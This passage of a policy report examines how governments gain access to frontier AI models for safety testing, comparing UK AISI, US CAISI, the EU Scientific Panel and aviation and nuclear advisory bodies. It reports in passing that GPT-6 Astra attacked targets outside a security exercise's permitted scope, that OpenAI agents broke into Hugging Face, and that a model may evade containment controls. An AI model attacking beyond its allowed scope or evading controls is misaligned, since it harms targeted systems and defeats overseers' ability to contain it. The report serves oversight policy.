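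Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the government once planned to legislate. It promised a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models and said it would place AISI on a statutory footing. A statute can secure a body's existence without obliging anyone to give it evidence, and the government described its aim as strengthening AISI's voluntary work with developers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Regulation at that point, such as a health regulator checking how a hospital uses a model, does not give anyone access to the model before its release.

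### The White House request

American control over British access became obvious in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, the order suspended access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. On its face, it applied to British officials as well as British customers. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until July 1. A week later, MPs on the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

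On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that is available only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI but let similar American organisations test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials worried that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist.

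On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The only reason a senior official gave was that they are American companies (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* reported the official as adding that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release less than three weeks earlier. Either American testers had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

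Accounts also differ on why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to the White House request. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. All three accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have followed the request without telling AISI about it.

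The White House dropped its request in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. He also credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. On October 12 he confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

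Only about six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech, and AISI was later able to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI regained its previously routine access through a diplomatic favour, which took a minister's personal effort and perhaps a king's.

### What AISI could still test

On September 28, while the White House request was still in force, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the permitted scope of a security exercise. It had collected that evidence before Astra's release, so nobody could withdraw it. A public tester that loses access can keep informing people for a while from its recent results, though these become less useful with each new model.

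Once Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were on sale, AISI could presumably query them as any customer could. But it would have been testing each model with its filters in place, which makes it hard to tell what the underlying model can do. Customers would also have already been exposed to any flaw it found.

No organisation outside the US could use Mythos 5.1, a model with deliberately relaxed safeguards, so the British government had to rely on what Anthropic and the American testers chose to share about it.

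AISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test models with published weights, because it can download them. A minister told the UK Parliament that AISI would test models from any country, whether open or closed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more open-weight models. Testing these models is useful because companies will adopt cheap ones whether or not anyone has examined them. But AISI gets the weights when everyone else does, so although it can warn users about a dangerous model, it can't get the developer to fix it before release.

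Writing in a personal capacity, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and with evaluation tools that safety nonprofits around the world now use. If AISI lost access to unreleased models, nonprofits could still use the tools, but AISI could no longer find vulnerabilities before release.

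The US government understandably wants to go first. If a model can break into well-defended networks, the government of the country where it was built will want to know before foreign officials do. But the time before a release is short, and a developer eager to sell its model won't extend it for a second government. If American testers go first and finish on launch day, AISI gets no pre-release access. The two governments could avoid this by testing together. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

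### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's access is also voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, covering tests before and after a model's release. Jackson notes that the agreements were not legally binding. In the same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have penalised developers for breaking safety rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the federal agreement that it was important for this to happen at the national level. Developers can use voluntary access as an argument against compulsory rules, which may be one reason they offer it.

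The agreements stayed in place when the institute became CAISI in 2025, and the government later extended them to other developers. An executive order in June acknowledged the risks of frontier models, but Perez quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Formally, CAISI therefore depends on goodwill as much as AISI does, but American developers have much stronger reasons to oblige their own government. In late June OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest. Perez finds that the request rested only on the voluntary agreements, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take two of Anthropic's models off the market and probably didn't want to risk the consequences of refusing.

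This kind of pressure gets testers access, but makes that access depend on the White House as well as on the companies. An administration that loses interest in testing can stop asking for access, or keep asking but never publish the results. The second is a realistic worry, since CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU has given the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, a legal right to examine frontier models, which no public body in the UK or the US has. On June 2, ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the appointment of the 60 independent experts on the Commission's Scientific Panel. These experts have no legal right of their own to examine the models.

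The AI Act gives the panel two ways to prompt the Commission to act. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, after informing a board of representatives from the member states.

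Article 91 lets the panel ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. The panel must substantiate its request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. If the Commission agrees, it demands the information in its own name, and a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

The Commission can also have a model evaluated under Article 92 if the documents it received were not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, and access to the source code. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access also risks a fine.

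Suppose some panel members read METR and Redwood's account of the attack on Hugging Face, and suspect that GPT-5.6 Sol still evades the controls meant to contain it. They could set out the published evidence in an alert and ask for the logs of OpenAI's later containment tests. If the Commission agreed, OpenAI would have to supply them. If the logs left doubts, the Commission could appoint two of the same experts to test the model themselves. In Britain, no official could require OpenAI to hand over the logs or allow the tests.

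At each step, however, the Act permits but does not require the Commission to act. The Commission can set an alert aside, decline to request the logs, or appoint different experts. The panel also has to explain why it needs information it hasn't seen. It can do this when it has a public report to cite, but doing so would be much harder if only the developer knew about the danger.

The Commission might have bad reasons for refusing to investigate, such as pressure from a trading partner, or good ones. The AI Office has limited staff, and the panel's 60 experts, with their varied interests, could easily suggest more investigations than it can run. A fair compromise would be to let the Commission refuse if it gives the panel written reasons.

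Timing also limits the Commission's power to evaluate, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The power is therefore clearest after a release, by which point AISI would ideally have finished its own evaluation. It is doubtful whether the power applies at all to a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that did most of the hacking in July.

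The panel's powers have had little time to produce results, because the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August. No alert from the panel seems to have become public by early December, though Article 90 doesn't require the panel to publish its alerts. So far AISI, which has no legal powers, has told the public far more about what frontier models can do. That may change, but a right of access is only useful to a body with the staff, equipment and willingness to use it.

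The enforcer also receives the evidence the panel gets this way, so a developer's engineers have less reason to be frank than HSSIB witnesses do.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides its secretariat. About 100 experts contribute, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it poses and how well the known precautions work, but it doesn't recommend policies.

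A review like this gives governments a common starting point. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that experts disagree about which AI risks are real and how likely they are. A minister with no scientific training can't settle these disagreements by reading rival papers, but the review can show her which claims a large and varied group accepts and where its members disagree. One British minister cited the report's 2025 edition in Parliament when he argued that risks might come from AI systems themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

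The 2025 edition says that developers often share limited information about their models, especially before a wide release, and that this makes it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change depends less on companies for its evidence, because it reviews atmospheric measurements that scientists can take without an oil company's permission. AI developers hold much of the equivalent data about frontier models.

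Publication also takes time. The first full edition came out in late January 2025 and covered research up to December 5, 2024. On December 20 OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than its predecessors on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front warning that progress might be faster than the report suggested. The public couldn't yet use o3, so the note relied largely on results OpenAI had chosen to announce.

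The International AI Safety Report has since tried to shorten the delay. It published two brief updates in autumn 2025 because its writers thought an annual report could no longer keep up, and the second full edition followed in February 2026. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a faster review could not have covered either event in the February edition, because both happened after it was published.

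The report is still useful because much of what it covers changes slowly, such as why models learn to deceive or the weaknesses of particular kinds of test. A government can rely on a year-old review when deciding whether to set up an incident investigator, but not when deciding whether a particular model should go on sale next week.

The report also depends on the testers for evidence that doesn't come from developers. When AISI publishes an evaluation, the next edition can cite it. If AISI loses access to new models, the review continues, but a larger share of its evidence comes from the companies' own system cards.

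### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel presents an annual report to a UN conference on AI governance. The report synthesises existing research that is relevant to policy, but does not prescribe policy. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

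The UN panel's findings may persuade governments that would distrust Bengio's review, which is run from London, because every member state had a say in creating the panel. That includes many poorer countries that have no AI institute and had little influence on the Bletchley process.

The UN panel has no better access to evidence. The resolution that created it doesn't require developers to answer the panel's questions, and the UN couldn't enforce such a requirement. The United States voted against the panel's appointment, and most of the leading developers are American. If the panel asked OpenAI for the training records of an unreleased model, OpenAI could ignore the request, and the US government would be unlikely to object.

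The UN panel and Bengio's report will draw on the same papers and miss the same unpublished tests, so their agreement on a point shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

### What British MPs recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence about AISI's position on October 13, the day after Narayan's speech. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and also asked them about their work with AISI. AISI then appeared alongside senior officials.

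The developers said they would not release an unsafe model. But the Society for Computers & Law reports that they apply different safety thresholds, and that each company judges whether its own systems meet them. The committee also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, so they can't reliably check those judgements. Former employees described contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from speaking up, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what is happening inside the companies.

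In its November report, the committee treated the lack of a statutory power to obtain models as a gap that Parliament should fill. It praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It therefore wanted a separate regulator to complement AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar case in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing.

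The government has neither accepted this nor ruled it out. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In early September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by AISI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), which they can decline.

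Burnham's own account of the danger supports going further. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes passages he read to MPs from a letter AISI had sent him. AISI told him that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Tests of a finished product reveal little about how much of a company's research its models already do, because that research happens inside the company. Burnham also telephoned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis to ask what they were seeing in their own research. That was sensible, but he had no independent way to check their answers.

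### Whether compulsion would cost cooperation

The main argument for keeping AISI's access voluntary is that willing developers give it more than a law could force them to. A cooperative company sends an early version of its model with some safeguards switched off, explains how the system works, and lets its engineers answer questions. If the law compelled the same company, its lawyers might send only what the statute listed, on the last permitted day. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly warns that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical adviser, though it recommends making AISI an independent body at arm's length from government.

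This argument has some merit. OpenAI gave AISI a version of Astra without its hacking classifiers, and a badly drafted law might have entitled AISI only to the released product. AISI also depends on experts who could earn more in industry, and some of them might not want to spend their time arguing with lawyers.

But the institute objects to AISI becoming a regulator, and a body can have a right to see evidence without being one. The NTSB can issue subpoenas and HSSIB can compel hospital staff to answer questions, yet neither can punish an airline or a hospital over what it finds. Companies still lend the NTSB their engineers, partly because they would rather take part in an investigation than be left out of it. A legal minimum of access can exist alongside voluntary cooperation, and a developer may share more if it knows it can't refuse everything.

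Developers' goodwill was also least reliable when AISI most needed it. In 2024 some developers reportedly kept back models they had agreed to share. In 2026 AISI didn't see a model whose relaxed safeguards made it particularly worth testing. Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. His own company's treatment of AISI in September, even if the White House was behind it, is a fair example of how quickly voluntary access can lapse.

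If Parliament legislates, it has to decide who should have the power to require access to models. Giving it only to a new regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan seems to, would put AISI in the same position as the EU's Scientific Panel, with another body deciding which models it may examine. That would keep AISI out of enforcement, but a cautious or overworked regulator could delay AISI's access. It seems better to give AISI its own right of access, enforceable in court, and to leave decisions about releases and fines to the regulator. The statute should cover logs, model versions without safeguards, and models that a company uses only internally. Otherwise, AISI would have a right to only the least informative kind of access.

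A British law would still have helped with only some of the models involved in September. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were commercial products, so Parliament could have made early access for AISI a condition of selling them in the UK. The White House had only made a request, and a legal duty would have given the companies a good reason to refuse that request. But the companies might instead have launched the models late in Britain, or not at all, which would have hurt British businesses.

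Mythos 5.1 had no users outside the US, so a condition on British sales wouldn't have covered it. Parliament could impose a duty on any developer with an office in London, but the model and most of the people who understand it would remain in America. If the US government issued another export order like the one in June, the developer would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. A British court could fine its London subsidiary, but that wouldn't give AISI access to the model. For models like this, the UK needs both a statute and an agreement with the US, preferably an agreement that commits both governments to testing at the same time.

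## How advice becomes action

An adviser can only tell people what it has found, even if it has good access to models. Somebody with legal power has to make a rule, order a repair or delay a release, and that person may be busy, unconvinced or under pressure from whoever would have to pay. Legislators have found several ways to make advice harder to ignore without making it binding.

### From recommendation to rule

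When the NTSB makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the department has a duty to respond, meaning a legal duty to answer publicly by accepting the recommendation or giving reasons for refusing it. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing. He can adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it, or refuse it, according to LegalFix's *§ 1135. Secretary of Transportation’s responses to safety recommendations*. According to PolicyRisk's *§1135 Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*, he must also give a timetable for whatever he accepts and explain whatever he refuses.

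Suppose the FAA agrees that airliners need a new device. Its staff draft a rule and estimate the costs and benefits, and a White House office reviews the draft if the rule is important enough. The FAA then publishes the proposal, collects comments from airlines, pilots and the public, and responds to the main ones before issuing the final rule. Airlines then usually get several years to install the device. These steps catch mistakes, but each also gives opponents a chance to cause delay.

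This legal duty covers only the Secretary, so it didn't apply to the Army after the Potomac collision. The NTSB's guide for recipients, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, lists "Please respond" as its first tip.

The NTSB also tracks its recommendations publicly. It labels each one "open" until the recipient has done what was needed, and usually says whether the response so far is acceptable. Recipients can propose a different way to achieve the same result. If the Secretary of Transportation fails to submit a required report on the recommendations, the NTSB must tell the responsible congressional committees, according to FindLaw's *§ 1135. Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*.

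By the NTSB's own count, recipients have carried out roughly 80 percent of its recommendations. That is a high share for a body that can't give orders, but it makes the NTSB's record look better than it is. The NTSB judges the responses itself, a corrected manual counts as much as new equipment for thousands of aircraft, and a remedy that arrives decades late still counts as a success. In December 1996, after the explosion of TWA Flight 800, the NTSB recommended making fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA did not issue a rule requiring this until July 2008. In 1970, the NTSB called for automatic controls that stop a train before a collision. Congress required them in 2008, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020.

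### Advice that must come before a decision

The UK's Climate Change Committee has a stronger position, because the government must get its advice before setting a carbon budget, a legal cap on the country's emissions over five years. If ministers set a different level from the one the committee advised, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must reply by October 15.

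Ministers set each of the UK's first six carbon budgets at or near the level the Climate Change Committee advised, but they have followed its advice on the measures needed to meet them much less closely. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emissions cuts required for the UK's 2030 target. Accepting a cap that will bind a later government is easier than paying to insulate houses now. An AI adviser should probably expect the same pattern. Ministers may readily adopt its safety thresholds for future models, then hesitate to act when a popular model crosses one.

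Since 1957, American nuclear regulators have had to get outside advice before deciding on a power reactor application. In 1956, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, told the Atomic Energy Commission that the committee didn't have enough information to be confident that the planned Fermi reactor could operate safely at its site near Detroit. The commission kept the committee's report from the public and let construction begin. Congress responded with a law that established the committee, required it to review every power reactor application, and required the commission to make the committee's reports public.

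The committee has never had a veto. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975, can approve a reactor against its advice. But because the committee will publish its opinion before the decision, applicants and the commission's staff have good reason to deal with its concerns first. (Part of the Fermi reactor's fuel did melt in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt, so the accident doesn't settle whether the committee was right about the site.)

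In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law allows. The statute at least set a minimum, which the Cyber Safety Review Board never had.

A legislature can go further and let advice take effect unless somebody overrules it. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up lists of American military bases to close. The president had to accept or reject each list as a whole, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress voted it down within 45 days. Congress never did, although its members had fought for years to keep individual bases open. Advice with this much force is close to a decision, so this approach suits occasional lists better than routine judgements about AI models.

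| Device | Example | What it adds | What the recipient can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | NTSB accident reports | Outsiders can press for action | Ignore the advice |
| Deadline for a reply | 90 days for the Secretary of Transportation | A written position that critics can examine | Refuse with reasons |
| Public tracking | The NTSB's "open" and "closed" labels | Old refusals stay visible | Leave a recommendation open for decades |
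| Compulsory referral | Reactor safeguards committee, Climate Change Committee | Advice arrives while the decision is still open | Decide differently |
| Automatic effect | Base-closure commission | Delay no longer defeats the advice | Overrule it before the deadline |

### The warnings before the Potomac collision

The FAA had plenty of evidence, cited by Homendy, that helicopters and airliners were coming too close together near Reagan National Airport. Pilots filed 85 reports of such close calls between February 2020 and October 2024. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. An FAA system designed to detect risky events produced 874 reports for the area from June 2022 to May 2025. The staff who reviewed those reports classified none as a near midair collision,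 because they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule.

Some FAA staff at the airport's control tower had identified a danger spot where the two aircraft later collided. They proposed changes to the helicopter charts but met resistance from higher up. In 2023 the FAA radar facility that sends traffic to the airport asked for a lower rate of arrivals. Its manager told investigators that the request did not go to higher levels because it was "too political". The FAA turned the request down without telling the facility why.

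These people were in effect internal advisers, and a duty to respond might have helped them. An official who had to write down why he was leaving the helicopter route unchanged would at least have had to look at the figures. Helicopter operators could have acted too, but most didn't know their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

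A duty to respond may achieve little by itself, as the history of one aviation technology shows. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B Out. Another system, ADS-B In, receives these broadcasts and warns pilots about nearby traffic. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA answered a narrower recommendation about air tours and other small commercial flights, saying that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more. The FAA had given a clear answer, as the law intends, but nothing changed.

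Accepting that narrower recommendation would not have put ADS-B In on the American Airlines jet. But in an NTSB simulation, the system would have first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction and distance. The real crew heard only "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before impact. After the collision, an FAA official told the investigators that the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In.

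### The dispute over the ALERT Act

Congress can order a regulator to do what an adviser recommends. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In. The Pentagon initially supported the bill but withdrew its support days before the House voted in February, citing costs and security risks. The bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

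House committee leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they said was meant to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations. On February 26, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to the committees that they "cannot support" the bill because many of its main provisions fell short, including the one on ADS-B In. The NTSB (2026) published the letter with a comparison of the bill and the recommendations. One of the NTSB's directors accused unnamed people of trying to "water-down" the advice.

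The public criticism seems to have worked. The committees met the NTSB over several weeks and rewrote the bill. In its late March *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the NTSB said the new text would require actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations". The two committees then approved the bill by 53 votes to 0 and 62 to 0. Reuters' *House Panels Advance Sweeping Aviation Safety Bill* (2026) quotes Homendy as calling the approval historic, because congressional committees had never before approved a bill covering all of the board's recommendations after a major air disaster. The full House passed it by 396 votes to 10.

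An adviser inside the Department of Transportation would have found it much harder to tell four senior members of Congress publicly that their bill wasn't good enough. Even after the NTSB gave its approval, victims' families said that the technologies the bill relied on weren't ready for sale, so airlines would ask for exemptions. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that the main pilots' union wanted full ADS-B In systems in airliners, while the bill allowed portable receivers as an alternative and gave operators until as late as the end of 2031. Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell also thought the requirement was too vague. The critics doubted that everyone would complete the work. The NTSB's statement was about what the bill would achieve if everyone did, so these objections are compatible with it.

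The two chambers then had to reconcile their bills. The NTSB pressed them to do so in July (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*), and the release of the Army's investigation in October added urgency, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On November 17, Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, but the military provisions remained under negotiation (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Cruz hoped to pass a final bill by the end of the year (The Straits Times, 2026, *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

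The most expensive recommendation had made real progress 18 years after the NTSB first issued it, but the rules for the kind of aircraft that hit the jet were still unsettled.

### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

An AI evaluator with the power to block a release wouldn't need to persuade anyone in this way. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement, in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. The duty to respond would fall on the developer, which would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

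Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks this makes the compulsory test close to advisory, because publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release and holding a developer liable after a catastrophe doesn't undo the harm. She adds that because the requirement lapses when CAISI runs out of time, it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan sees legitimate value in not letting one government office decide what a company may release, but thinks that giving up the only binding way to stop a release meaningfully reduces safety.

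CAISI would often run out of time. Between September 1 and September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone released five models that an evaluator would have wanted to see. A developer could also make a missed deadline more likely by handing over its model late or providing too few copies. The evaluation period should therefore start only when the evaluator has all the access the law requires. The extension needs a limit too, or an underfunded office could block a model indefinitely by failing to act.

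### Giving the evaluator a veto

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would solve this problem by making AISI a regulator, so that the people who discover a danger work for the organisation that can stop it. AISI would license the training of models above 10²⁵ operations, the data centres that could train them, and applications built on licensed models. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model's shutdown, with advice from a separate scientific group.

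Licensing might leave AISI too little capacity for testing, however. Data centres would need a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, which roughly a hundred high-end AI chips or fewer can reach, so AISI would have to deal with many universities and small companies. The plan would also forbid using AI systems to improve other AI systems. Developers already do this, so AISI would begin its new role in a legal fight with the companies whose help it needs for testing.

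*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes combining investigation with enforcement instead. Before a public release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in this case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. A government agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary, find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

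This definition of an incident is better than most of those now in force because it doesn't require a death. Requiring every developer to fix a flaw found at one of them is also sensible. But Ortega's agency would both investigate incidents and make rules, whereas in aviation, which he cites as a model, the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules. If his agency ordered a safeguard that later failed, it would have to investigate its own order. The proposal also focuses on publicly released models, although Ortega says it could in principle extend to internal ones.

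### What a veto does to candour and neutrality

Developers may tell a licensing body less than they tell a tester that can't punish them, but drug regulation suggests that the power to refuse approval also helps a regulator get information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives extensive trial data because a company that withholds the data can't sell its drug. An AI evaluator with a veto could likewise get every document the law listed as a condition of release. It would be less likely to hear about things nobody had thought to list, such as an engineer's private doubt about a test, and these are often what an investigator most needs to know.

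An evaluator's neutrality seems harder to protect if it also approves models. Once it has approved a model, any later evidence of danger is also evidence that it made a mistake. Developers will challenge unfavourable results in court, so its scientists may come to prefer tests that are easy to defend over tests that are informative. Ministers who want a model released or blocked would also have a reason to pressure the people testing it.

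The FDA protects some of its advice from these pressures by consulting committees of outside experts, who vote in public but cannot approve or refuse anything. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found in 2019 that the agency went against its committees' advice 22 percent of the time between 2008 and 2015. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of one committee thought the main trial showed that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was effective. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021. Three members resigned, Medicare restricted coverage, and the manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024. The committee couldn't prevent a doubtful approval, but its public vote gave doctors and insurers good reason to be cautious.

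This division would suit frontier AI better than an evaluator with a veto. AISI or CAISI would publish what it measured, and a separate regulator would decide whether to allow the release and explain any decision against the evaluator's advice. The extra step would take time, which matters a great deal when a new model is about to go on sale.

### Months of advice, weeks between models

| Interval | Length |
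|---|---|
| Potomac collision to the NTSB's urgent recommendations | 41 days |
| Urgent recommendations to the FAA's removal of the route | 3 days |
| Collision to the final report | Over 12 months |
| NTSB's final vote to the agreement on civilian aircraft | Nearly 10 months |
| Time the Secretary of Transportation has to reply | 90 days |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra to release of GPT-6.2 Astra | About 11 weeks |

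The NTSB was not especially slow, since international guidance recommends publishing a final accident report within 12 months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). But if AISI had made a recommendation about GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, and OpenAI had had 90 days to reply, the reply would have been due on December 2, when OpenAI was already selling the next version.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that the differences between the two fields can be as useful as the similarities. Time is one of those differences. A committee can reasonably spend months on a reactor's design because the reactor will operate for decades, whereas an AI model may be the best available for only a few weeks.

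Some advice about AI applies just as well to the next model, such as a recommendation to isolate test environments from the internet, keep logs for two years or let the on-call engineer stop a test. Ordinary recommendations with a 90-day deadline for replies would work for this kind of advice, but they would be too slow for a dangerous ability that testers discover nine days before a launch.

### Emergency referral to a separate enforcer

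The NTSB releases its most serious findings before its final report. On March 11, 2025, it issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route. One asked the FAA to close part of the route whenever certain runways were in use. Three days later, the FAA removed that part from its charts, which the NTSB recorded as exceeding its recommendation. The FAA used its own authority to act on the NTSB's evidence, so the NTSB didn't need enforcement power and the FAA didn't need to run the investigation.

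The FAA was much slower before the collision. It took more than a year to answer the NTSB's October 2023 letter about ADS-B In, and then refused. An AI evaluator would usually have to refer a problem before anyone had been hurt, when a regulator is most tempted to wait, so the enforcer needs a duty to decide on each referral. The verifiers' referrals under the FRONTIER Act and the EU Scientific Panel's alerts would both carry more weight if the enforcer had to decide within a few days and later publish its reasons.

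A short automatic hold, perhaps of ten days, should prevent a developer from releasing the model while the regulator reads the referral. The hold would be most valuable for models with published weights. If the regulator did nothing, the hold would end and the developer could go ahead, but everyone would know that the regulator had failed to decide.

An automatic hold would give the evaluator a little power over releases, which could make developers trust it less. The regulator can limit this by specifying in advance which results require a referral. For example, it might require one if an agent attacked forbidden targets in more than a certain share of test runs, over a minimum number of runs. AISI would then report a measurement without judging how much danger the public should accept. Developers would still be more guarded about anything close to the threshold, but a short list of triggers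 would leave most conversations unaffected.

In the US, an emergency referral could at least go to the Commerce Department, which can use export controls. Britain has no regulator that could receive one. If AISI found a serious danger in a model due for release the following week, it could tell the developer and the prime minister, who could ask the company to wait.
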